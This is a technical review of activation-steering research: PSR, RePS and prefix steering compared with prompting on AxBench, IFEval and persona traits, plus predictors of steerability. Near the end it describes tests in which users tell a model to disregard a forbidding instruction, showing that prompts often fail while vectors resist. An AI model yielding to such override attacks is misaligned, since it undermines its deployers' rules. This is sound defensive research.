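$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with prompt}} - h_i^{\text{without prompt}}$$

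The answer text is the same in both runs, so $\Delta_i$ is the prompt's contribution at token $i$. In this sense, prompting is a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself.

A fixed vector could reproduce this contribution only if every $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and the same size. The sizes clearly differ. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sycophancy prompt changed some tokens strongly and barely changed others. The strongest changes came at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and at points where the answer could become sycophantic or not. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar patterns with other traits and models. This supports one explanation for the AxBench result, which is that a fixed vector has to apply at every token the strength needed at only a few.

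Their replacement, called a Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) model, keeps a single direction $z$ but sets the strength separately for each token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; h_i\cdot w + b)\; z$$

The learned values $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to steer each token based on its own activation, and $\alpha$ still scales the whole effect. A PSR model can act at one layer or at all of them. It can be trained either to match the prompted activations as closely as possible or to make the prompted answers more probable, regardless of how the activations change. In the persona and IFEval tests, Heyman and Vandeputte trained mainly on coherent answers in which the prompt had worked, so a PSR model could in principle perform better than the prompting it imitates.

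They tested personas on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The scores below, out of 100, show how strongly each trait came through when the steering strength was set so that the text was as coherent as under prompting. All the trained methods in the table learned to match activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
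| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at every layer beat prompting on all three models, though only narrowly on the two Llamas. The plain difference in means, the method closest to CAA here, scored less than half as high as prompting. Setting the strength per token helped a lot when steering one layer but made little difference when steering every layer, where fixed vectors did better on one model. Heyman and Vandeputte found that when fixed vectors act on every layer, the activations end up fairly close to the prompted ones anyway, which suggests that later layers redistribute the steering effect to the right tokens. So they were right that a fixed vector does not imitate a prompt, but a method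 can match prompting without per-token strength, and steering more layers helped more than varying the strength by token.

On AxBench, PSR at every layer scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. Fixed vectors at every layer scored 0.783 and 1.053. PSR beat prompting because its answers included more of the concept, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. At a single layer of the larger model, varying the strength per token did not help, as PSR scored 0.900 and a fixed vector 0.903.

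The results were weaker on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 kinds of formatting instruction. This table shows how often the models complied.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Fixed vector, one layer | 11.6% | 10.7% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
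| PSR, one layer | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| PSR, every layer | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompting | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| Prompting and PSR, one layer | 89.8% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 93.1% |

These versions were trained to make the prompted answers more probable, which mostly worked better here than training to match activations. For several kinds of instruction, training to match activations made hardly any progress, so one direction per layer is probably too simple to capture the prompt's effect.

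PSR applied at every layer lost to prompting on three of the four models, by 14 points on Gemma-2-9B. This was partly because five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail that varies, such as how many sections to write, and a vector for "write in sections" can't specify the number. Without those five, PSR at every layer beat prompting on three of the four models, but people often use prompts for instructions that include such details. Using both methods together gave the best results but somewhat reduced coherence, which fell from 81.5 to 75.5 on Mistral-7B.

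### Steering only a few tokens

Most steering methods add the vector to every token the model writes. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, thought this damaged the text. They also objected to choosing each vector's strength after training, which can mean sampling hundreds of steered answers per concept.

They dealt with the second problem by training the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$. In one training step, the product of the two changes by

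$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

Bao and colleagues required that none of the three terms vanish or explode as the model gets wider, so if either $\alpha$ or $v$ learns faster, the other has to learn proportionally more slowly. For a model whose activations have $n$ numbers, they scaled the learning rate of $\alpha$ with $\sqrt{n}$ and that of $v$ with $1/\sqrt{n}$. The starting values and learning rates still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model, and the same settings can then be used for every concept.

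To limit the damage, they steered only four tokens, the first two and the last two of the prompt. The model then writes its answer without further steering, but every new token can attend to the four altered ones, which is also how a prompt has its effect. Trained with preferences, these prompt-only vectors scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, where prompting scored 0.698, and 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting scored 1.075. On Qwen2.5-32B, they scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting.

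That last result was the best any single vector had achieved against prompting on a large model, but it did not carry over to longer prompts. Bao and colleagues steered the models towards AxBench concepts while they solved arithmetic word problems in prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, correct answers | Gemma-2-9B, steering score | Qwen2.5-32B, correct answers | Qwen2.5-32B, steering score |
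|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
| Prompting | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 4.2% | 0.75 | 6.9% | 0.90 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 66.8% | 0.58 | 79.2% | 1.08 |

Prompting did better on both measures, and the models almost entirely lost the ability to do arithmetic when every token was steered. The vectors came from the same kind of training that had scored 0.886 and 0.982 on AxBench. AxBench's judge doesn't check whether answers are correct, so closing the gap on AxBench alone doesn't show that steered models keep their accuracy.

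Steering fewer tokens may also help untrained vectors. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, published in October, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied ordinary difference-in-means directions for one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. They call this Prefix Steering.

They also worked out when changing one token can have the same effect as adding another to the prompt. An attention head takes a weighted average of the information in earlier tokens. Suppose the last token has weight $a_n$ and information $u_n$, and an extra prompt token would bring $a_p$ and $u_p$. Steering the last token has the same effect on the average if it gives that token

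$$a_n' = a_n + a_p, \qquad u_n' = \frac{a_n u_n + a_p u_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

so that one altered token does the work of two. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, a steering vector exists that does this. For example, with weights of 3 and 1 and information of 2 and 6, the altered token needs a weight of 4 and information of 3.

The proof covers one attention head at one layer, with everything else held fixed. The attention weights depend on which later token is being processed, so a match that is exact for one token can be off for another. In measurements of real attention in OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens to imitate. The proof makes it plausible that a brief steering intervention can act like a short prompt, but it gives no reason to expect one vector to replace a long prompt.

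In tests on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, Prefix Steering often kept much of the control of full steering while reducing the models' general ability less. Whether it beat prompting depended on the task. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and making models put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over making models write the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggested that the models tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency. Similarly, a vector had worked better than an instruction at making the censored Qwen models honest.

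The formatting tasks also show that brief steering can have a lasting effect, because the final answer comes after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning. It is unclear how the effect lasts. The altered activations might keep influencing later tokens, or the first steered words might be enough to shape the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that begins with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal with or without steering.

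Bao and colleagues had written that difference-in-means vectors can't easily be turned into prompt-only ones. Zhu and Zhu got good results with something close to that. Both could be right, because Zhu and Zhu tested broad behaviours such as refusal and did not try AxBench's narrower concepts.

### Better vectors without training

Researchers can also improve a vector without training it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method the same and varied the text they took the activations from. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention something such as coffee, adopt a style such as heavy emoji use, refuse, or talk nonsense. The scores are the share of answers that were readable and showed the behaviour.

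| Text behind the vector | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the moment just before the model begins to answer, and the worst came from text that already showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues concluded that steering works through the model's representation of what it is about to do, and that a record of what it has already done is much less useful. On 16 tasks with definite answers, such as giving an antonym, activations from before the answer also steered far better than activations that included it.

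This may be part of the problem with CAA, which takes its activations at the answer letter, after the model has chosen. In the table, the corresponding set-up (last token, with an answer) did about half as well as stopping before the answer. But a single letter is very different from a written reply, and Ye and colleagues did not rerun the CAA datasets.

They then improved the vectors by subtracting the activation for the same question without the instruction and examples, which removes what the question contributes. For averaged vectors, using this in place of the usual subtraction of opposite examples raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen. None of this requires computing gradients or training a steering strength.

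These gains are large, but they are over other vectors; Ye and colleagues did not compare steering with prompting. They also reported the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, which inflates the absolute scores, though the advantage of reading before the answer held up when they chose the settings on separate questions. The best vectors came from a model that had just read an instruction to produce the target behavior, so in effect they capture a prompt.

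### The later AxBench scores compared

In the table below, "yes" means the method steered one layer and used AxBench's usual 500 concepts and answer length, so its score can be compared with the original scores. "AxBench's own" means the team reused the benchmark's scoring procedure, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Model and layer | Judge | Score | Prompting | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
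| RePS vector | Gemma-2-2B, 10 | AxBench's own | 0.756 | 0.698 | Yes |
| RePS vector | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | AxBench's own | 0.606 | 0.731 | Yes |
| RePS vector | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | AxBench's own | 0.892 | 1.075 | Yes |
| RePS vector | Gemma-3-27B, 24 | AxBench's own | 1.269 | 1.547 | No: 100 concepts, longer answers |
| Fixed vector trained to match a prompt | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | AxBench's own | 0.903 | 1.075 | Yes |
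| Prompt-only vector | Gemma-2-2B, 10 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.803 | 0.698 | Yes |
| Prompt-only vector | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.905 | 1.075 | Yes |
| Prompt-only vector | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 | GPT-4o-mini | 1.102 | 1.060 | No: 100 concepts, another model family |
| PSR | Gemma-2-2B, every layer | AxBench's own | 0.871 | 0.731 | No: steers every layer |
| PSR | Gemma-2-9B, every layer | AxBench's own | 1.120 | 1.075 | No: steers every layer |
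| HyperSteer | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.608 | 0.762 | No: new concepts |
| HyperSteer | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.934 | 1.091 | No: new concepts |
| FLAS | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 1.015 | 0.762 | No: new concepts |
| FLAS | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | GPT-4o-mini | 1.113 | 1.091 | No: new concepts |

Three teams each used a different method to train a single vector for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and all three vectors scored about 0.9, which may be close to the most a single vector can achieve at that layer. The methods that outperformed prompting on this model varied the edit from token to token.

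The prompting scores also deserve some suspicion, because every comparison on Gemma-2 uses prompts from AxBench's original one-attempt procedure, while the steering methods had a year of new ideas and extensive tuning. LoRA's scores show how much a neglected baseline can improve. On layer 20's concepts for Gemma-2-2B, LoRA scored 0.641 in AxBench and 0.793 with RePS. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a tuned LoRA reached 0.914 on the same model, ahead of the 0.867 scored by that paper's own method, a trained "shift adapter". A year of work on the prompts might also have raised their scores, but none of these teams reported trying.

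Two further papers give reasons not to rely too heavily on AxBench. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counts a method's score only if the method reaches a minimum level of fluency and relevance, and finds that the methods with the strongest steering effects lose the most as that minimum rises. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained and that its test questions aren't tailored to particular concepts. A method might do well on fine-grained concepts and badly on the broad traits that steering was first meant to control, or the reverse.

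### What is left of the original claim

In 2023, steering was attractive because it needed only a few contrasting examples and no gradients. It added one vector at one layer, at a strength that anyone could adjust. The methods that now compete with prompting lack most of these advantages. RePS needs 72 pairs of answers and a training run for every concept. PSR starts from up to 1,000 answers by a prompted model for each persona. HyperSteer and FLAS are first trained on 16,000 concepts.

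AxBench reports that the data costs less than a cent per concept, so the expense is not a serious objection. A bigger problem for the claim is that a trained vector is hard to tell apart from fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues themselves compared theirs to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only the constants a model adds to its activations. When such a vector beats prompting, training on examples is at least partly responsible, and nobody had doubted that such training could change a model's behaviour.

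Some of the original advantages remain. The model's weights are unchanged, and the edit uses no context and can be removed at any time. Most of these methods also still let the developer adjust its strength.

But several of these methods also depend on having a good prompt. PSR learns from answers that a prompt has already produced, and the best vectors that Ye and colleagues found came from models that had just read an instruction. A developer with a prompt that works will usually use it. If no prompt works, PSR has no answers to learn from, and the developer has to get examples of the behaviour from somewhere else. RePS, for example, trains on answers that another model wrote.

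## The reply that steering suits some behaviours, which can be identified beforehand

Besides training better vectors, proponents can answer steering's uneven results with a narrower claim, that a vector works when the model represents the behaviour as one consistent direction and that developers can check for this beforehand. If that is right, the failures that Tan and colleagues found matter much less, because developers could use steering for the behaviours that suit it and prompting or fine-tuning for the rest.

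The narrower claim deals only with steering's unreliability. Even where a vector does what its maker intended, a written instruction might do it better.

### Screening vectors with a small trial

In November 2024, six researchers, including Tan, Braun and Krueger, observed that steering vectors which work in the setting they were made for tend to work in other settings too. Testing a vector in a few contexts might therefore show, with fairly little effort, whether it is generally effective. They gave refusal as a use that steering might suit. All six helped write at least one of the studies that found steering unreliable, so this reply came from critics as well as proponents.

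A small trial would easily reveal the worst vectors. If a vector backfires on a third of inputs, the chance that 30 random questions include no failures is about 1 in 190,000. If it backfires on 3% of inputs, that chance is 40%, so a trial with no failures doesn't show that a vector is safe to use everywhere.

The trial also has to resemble the intended use. The corrigibility vector that Pres and colleagues made worked only when the question came with lettered options, so someone who tested it only on multiple-choice questions could have approved a vector that fails in conversation.

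### Two measures of how a model represents a behaviour

Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the activations used to compute a steering vector, which a developer can inspect before steering. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 with CAA vectors for 36 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had used. They computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the analysis but uses the same model, layer and datasets, so it isn't an independent replication.

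Their first measure is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector $v$ and the differences $\Delta_i$ that CAA averages to make it:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot v}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is close to 1 if the differences all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in many directions. In this invented example, all the differences have the same length, but the two sets agree to different degrees:

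| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| Question 2 | (4, −3) | (3, 4) |
| Question 3 | (3, 4) | (3, −4) |
| Question 4 | (3, −4) | (−5, 0) |
| Average length of the differences | 5 | 5 |
| Steering vector | (3.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Directional agreement | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In set A, the vector points roughly the right way for every question. In set B, question 4 needs a push to the left but the vector pushes right, so increasing the steering strength would make the result worse. The vector for set B is also much shorter, because the differences partly cancel when averaged.

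The second measure is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and computed the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the activations with and without the behaviour, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Suppose the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and about 2% of activations lie closer to the other group's average. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 1 and the share is 31%, so it is hard to tell from an activation's position on the line whether it goes with the behaviour.

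### How well the measures predict steering

Both measures went with better steering. The thesis reports significant rank correlations between each of them and a dataset's steerability rank, its average steering effect and its share of anti-steerable inputs. The extremes differed clearly:

| | Most steerable datasets | Least steerable datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-steerable inputs | 9.5% to 22.5% | About half |
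| Average length of the differences, divided by the vector's length | About 2 | More than 4 |
| Activations with and without the behaviour | Clearly separate | Overlapping |

The first row covers the six datasets at each end, and its range comes from different ways of making the vector.

The second row also allows a rough estimate of the agreement itself. If all the differences had the same length, agreement would equal the vector's length divided by that shared length, as it does in the example. The real lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, so agreement was probably around 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable. At 0.5, a typical difference would have pointed about 60 degrees away from the vector, even in the most steerable datasets.

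With 36 datasets, a rank correlation of about 0.33 is enough to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and a correlation that weak would be little help in deciding whether to steer a particular behaviour. Braun and colleagues also didn't propose a cut-off score below which a developer should give up on a vector.

Part of the link with effect size is probably also built into the method. CAA adds the vector at its original length, and the vector is shorter when the differences it averages disagree. The effect at a given steering strength would then be smaller even if the vector's direction were good. The link with anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because changing a vector's length generally doesn't change which way it pushes the model.

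Braun and colleagues' comparison of seven prompt types is a harder test for directional agreement. The types combine three elements: a filled-in answer (as in ordinary CAA), an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. Adding instructions or examples made the differences agree much more in direction. For most datasets, ten pairs without a filled-in answer produced almost the same vector as the full set. But these vectors steered no better than the ordinary ones.

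So agreement can rise without steering improving. A likely reason is that every pair contains the same two opposed instructions, so the contrast between them appears in every difference, whether or not it captures the behaviour. A developer who used agreement to choose between prompts could easily choose badly. However, the test may have slightly favoured ordinary CAA, because all the questions used CAA's format.

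### Predictions about single inputs

Each measure gives one score per dataset, so a developer cannot tell from it whether a vector will work on the next user's question. Even in the six most steerable datasets, the vector pushed between one in eleven and one in four inputs the wrong way, depending on the prompt type.

The thesis also gives a reason to doubt that a better score for the behaviour would fix this. Vectors made from different prompt types mostly succeeded on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8, but they succeeded on different inputs within those datasets. For some pairs of prompt types, the inputs that one vector steered well tended to be those the other steered badly. Whether an input is steerable therefore depends partly on how the vector was made.

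Predicting whether steering will work in a single case may require information from the input itself. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues, working within one chat setting, used the model's activations early in its answer to predict which combinations of prompt, concept and strength would succeed. This could help a system abandon a failing attempt, but only after the model has started writing. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* planned to use this method as a baseline but didn't score it, because the experiment never produced the success labels the method needs.

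### Predictions about new behaviours

Braun and colleagues kept their training and test questions apart, so they predicted results on new questions. But they found the relationship and measured its strength on the same 36 behaviours, which they had chosen partly because Tan and colleagues had shown that some steered well and others badly. A stricter test would score new behaviours before steering them.

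Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, came close to such a test. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to narcissism to impersonating Albert Einstein, and found that a larger separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict success. The correlation with the average trait score was −0.045 and the rank correlation was −0.122, and neither was significant.

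This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that a bigger difference makes a better vector. It counts less against Braun and colleagues, because the size of a difference is not the same as directional agreement or $d'$, which divides the separation by the spread. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. They judged success by how much of the trait the steered answers showed, without subtracting how much the model would have shown without steering.

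The type of behaviour was more informative. Bas and Novak compared steering with a one-line prompt that told the model who or what to be, and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each trait came through, out of 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
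| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style and formatting, the fifth type, gave very mixed results. Bas and Novak concluded that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate Marie Curie convincingly. If that holds up, a developer could judge whether a behaviour suits steering from its description, without using activations.

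However, they seem to have arrived at this rule after seeing the results. They had built the dataset as a scale from simple formatting cues to complex public figures, but the scores don't follow that scale, since steering worked much better for abstract personality traits than for pirates. The rule needs testing on behaviours they didn't use to form it.

The trait scores also make steering look better than it was. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88. The steered averages appear to include very high steering strengths, so a well-tuned vector might do less damage. But a two- or three-point lead on the trait is a weak reason to choose steering if the answers are this much worse.

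### A different predictor

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposed a score based on the model's output instead of the agreement between examples. The score uses prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". At each layer, Billa used the logit lens to turn the activation into token scores and counted how often the right answer already ranked first.

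The reasoning is similar to that behind Arad and colleagues' output score. If $C$ is the conversion into token scores, then roughly

$$C(h + v) \approx C(h) + C(v)$$

so adding $v$ should help if $C(v)$ favours the wanted token. A layer where the logit lens finds the right answers is a layer where the model already stores the concept in a form that its output can use.

Billa tested the score on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. A concept's best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also predicted which concepts could be steered in Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so a developer could screen concepts on a small model first.

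Steering almost never worked on concepts with a score near zero, and including them raises the overall correlations. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 on three others, including both of the largest. On an earlier set of five more varied tasks, including arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Billa attributed this to differences in the number of answers and the format of the prompts, and built the 24 matched concepts to remove those differences. That is reasonable for finding out why steering works, but the behaviours a developer wants to compare won't come in matched formats.

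Billa's results also show that separation isn't enough for steering to work. A classifier trained on the activations could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer of the model, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. AxBench had shown a similar gap between detecting a concept and producing it. A developer therefore can't choose a layer just by checking where a classifier succeeds. Billa's results don't refute Braun and colleagues, who measured separation along the steering vector itself and at a single middle layer.

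It is unclear how far Billa's score applies to the behaviours that made steering attractive. Sycophancy, for example, has no single right token. Billa steered refusal successfully at a middle layer in a small demonstration, but explained that success by how well the activations separated. That explanation is closer to Braun's account than to one based on the logit lens.

*Look Before You Steer* tries to predict only how strongly an SAE feature must be steered to work. Features whose directions lie close to those of other features tended to work at lower strengths, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. The proposed explanation is that pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours. All the features were for refusal, so the result may help a developer choose a feature for a given behaviour, but it doesn't help them choose which behaviour to steer.

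### What to do when the score is low

Braun's thesis suggests using a more flexible method than one fixed vector when the score is low, because the behaviour may need different changes in different contexts.

Suppose, for example, that a model arranged the days of the week in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday would point in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, and the average of all seven steps would be zero. The model would represent the days well, but no single steering vector could move every day to the next. A rotation could, because it moves each point in a direction that depends on where the point starts.

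Some evidence supports this explanation. The thesis cites research on small recurrent networks in which distance along a direction marked different categories instead of more or less of one thing, and research on language models that found features spread over several dimensions. It also found that the lengths of the differences varied by about the same proportion in steerable and unsteerable datasets, so the poor results don't seem to have the simpler explanation that inputs need very different amounts of steering in the same direction.

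For the same dataset, the seven prompt types produced vectors that worked about equally well but often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The thesis interprets these vectors as different linear approximations of one non-linear representation. They could also share a small component that produces the steering effect and differ in everything else, which would not require a non-linear representation.

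Low agreement may also occur because a dataset mixes several behaviours, each with its own good direction, or because its questions are poor. The answer format may matter too, since Tan and colleagues found vectors that worked better for one answer letter than for the other. In these cases, cleaning or splitting the data would help more than a non-linear method.

Braun tried two other ways of finding a direction that separates the two groups of activations, and both separated even the least steerable datasets with almost no overlap. This is weak evidence that a good steering direction exists and CAA misses it, because Braun fitted the directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each and checked them on the same activations. With more dimensions than activations, a direction that separates the two groups almost always exists, even if the labels are random.

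Billa gives more specific advice. Alongside the logit lens, Billa trained a small non-linear network to recover the right answer from each layer's activations, and used the two results together:

| Logit lens | Non-linear network | Billa's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Use an ordinary difference-in-means vector |
| Fails | Succeeds | Try a non-linear method, or perhaps SAE features |
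| Fails | Fails | No steering method will work at this layer |

On Gemma-2-2B, all five of the varied tasks fell into the middle row at layer 15, where ordinary vectors had no effect. Ordinary vectors did work at later layers, so changing the layer was a simpler remedy than using a non-linear method. At layer 22, for example, a vector from London to Paris made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while the same approach at layer 13 changed nothing. A low score at one layer is therefore a reason to try another layer first.

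The advice for the middle row is untested. Billa left the prediction about SAE features to future work, and steering with an SAE feature usually means adding a fixed direction, so it is an odd remedy for a problem with fixed directions. The thesis doesn't include a test of a non-linear method either. If non-linearity is the cause, flexible methods should help most with the behaviours that have the lowest agreement and hardly at all with those that have the highest. The gains that FLAS and other adaptive methods made on AxBench fit the idea that one fixed vector is too simple, but those comparisons didn't sort concepts by agreement, and the methods also had far more training.

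The measures may not save much work for a developer who already has a vector. Computing agreement or $d'$ requires the same activations as making the vector, and once the vector is made, trying it on a few dozen questions takes little more work and tests its actual effect. The measures would be more useful where trials take a lot of work, for instance when people have to read and grade long answers.

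## The reply that steering does jobs prompting cannot

A developer can accept that prompting usually works better and still want a steering vector for jobs that prompting does badly. Proponents have suggested four: saving computation, holding a model to a rule when the user argues against it, exposing behaviour that a model hides, and keeping an unwanted trait out of a model during training. If prompting fails at one of these, its lead on AxBench matters little there. Showing that it fails requires testing a good prompt on the same job. Researchers did this for most of the four, and steering did much better on some than on others.

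### Saving computation

A prompt takes up room in the context, and the model attends to it again for every token it writes. A steering vector avoids both problems. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) still list saving context as one of steering's advantages over prompting.

Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, had already answered this argument in a 2025 blog post, *On representation steering*. Wu agreed that steering takes very little memory and computation, but argued that a short prompt does too, so efficiency is not an obvious reason to prefer steering.

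For every token it has read, a model keeps two vectors per layer, a key and a value, so that later tokens can attend to that token without processing it again. These vectors make up the key-value cache. If a steering prompt has $x$ tokens and the whole context has $C$, the prompt's share of the cache is

$$\frac{x\,(d_k+d_v)\,L}{C\,(d_k+d_v)\,L} = \frac{x}{C}$$

where $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the widths of the keys and values and $L$ is the number of layers. Everything except the token counts cancels. A 100-token prompt in a 4,096-token context therefore takes up 2.4% of the cache.

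For the extra computation per new token, Wu's formula is

$$\frac{x\,(2d_k+d_v)}{4H^2 + C\,(2d_k+d_v)}$$

The numerator is the work of attending to the prompt, and the denominator is that of attending to the whole context plus the multiplications by the model's weights, which depend on the activation length $H$. Wu's example is a 7-billion-parameter model with $H = 4{,}096$ and $d_k = d_v = 64$.

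The percentages in the post's text and table don't match each other or this formula. For a 400-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the text gives 0.001%, the table gives 0.06%, and the formula gives 0.11%. The width of 64 is also too small, because a model of this size typically has 32 attention heads in each layer, and their keys together are about as long as the activation, which has 4,096 numbers. The next table gives recomputed figures for a 100-token prompt.

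| Whole context | Share of the cache | Extra computation in Wu's table | Wu's formula, recomputed | Recomputed with keys and values 4,096 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 19.5% | 0.39% | 0.029% | 1.7% |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.028% | 1.0% |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.6% | 0.016% | 0.027% | 0.5% |

Even the last column is probably too high, because the formula seems to omit the second module in each layer, which usually has about twice as many weights as the attention part. Including it would reduce the 1.0% to about 0.5%.

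Wu's conclusion still holds for short prompts after these corrections, although the post overstates it. It puts a 50- to 400-token prompt's share of computation or cache below 0.06% once the context passes 4,000 tokens, but a 400-token prompt takes up almost 10% of the cache at that length. With the wider keys, a 100-token prompt adds about 26 million numbers to the cache, 6,400 times as many as the vector has. At two bytes per number, that is 52 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model's weights, so few developers would choose steering to save that memory.

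Long prompts take up more of the cache. A 10,000-token set of worked examples in front of a 4,096-token conversation would fill 71% of it. Replacing those examples with a vector is only worthwhile if the vector steers as well as they do, and Wu's comparison assumes that the methods perform about equally. On the larger censored Qwen model, 16 worked examples made answers more honest than steering did.

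A trained vector also takes time to prepare. Wu and colleagues needed five to eight minutes to train a RePS vector for one concept, after hundreds of runs to find good training settings. A developer can write and try several prompts in that time.

### Suppressing something the user asks for

A user can't argue against a steering vector as they can against an instruction in a prompt. In May 2025, Wu and colleagues claimed that vectors trained with RePS, their preference-based method, resist attacks that defeat prompting. They tested prompting in the same setting, which makes their comparison much better than most of those supporting the other replies.

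They first tested suppression of the AxBench concepts without an attack. They rewrote ordinary requests to invite a concept, then tried to keep that concept out of the answers. The prompting method used an instruction to avoid the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and the steering method applied the vector at a negative strength. The scoring was the same as in AxBench, except that the concept rating $c$ became $2 - c$, so an answer scored best when it was fluent and relevant and left the concept out.

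| Model | Instruction | RePS vector, better layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.397 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.447 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.297 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.258 | 1.031 |

The instruction won on all four models, so steering has no general advantage at suppression.

The attacks used a different set of 20 concepts, mostly formatting rules that a program can check, such as answering in emojis, in capital letters or only in Spanish. In one kind of attack, the user told the model to disregard the instruction that forbade the concept. Wu and colleagues placed that instruction either before or after the user's message. They also tested the same 20 concepts without an attack.

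| Method | 12B, no attack | 12B, attack | 27B, no attack | 27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the message | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the message | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

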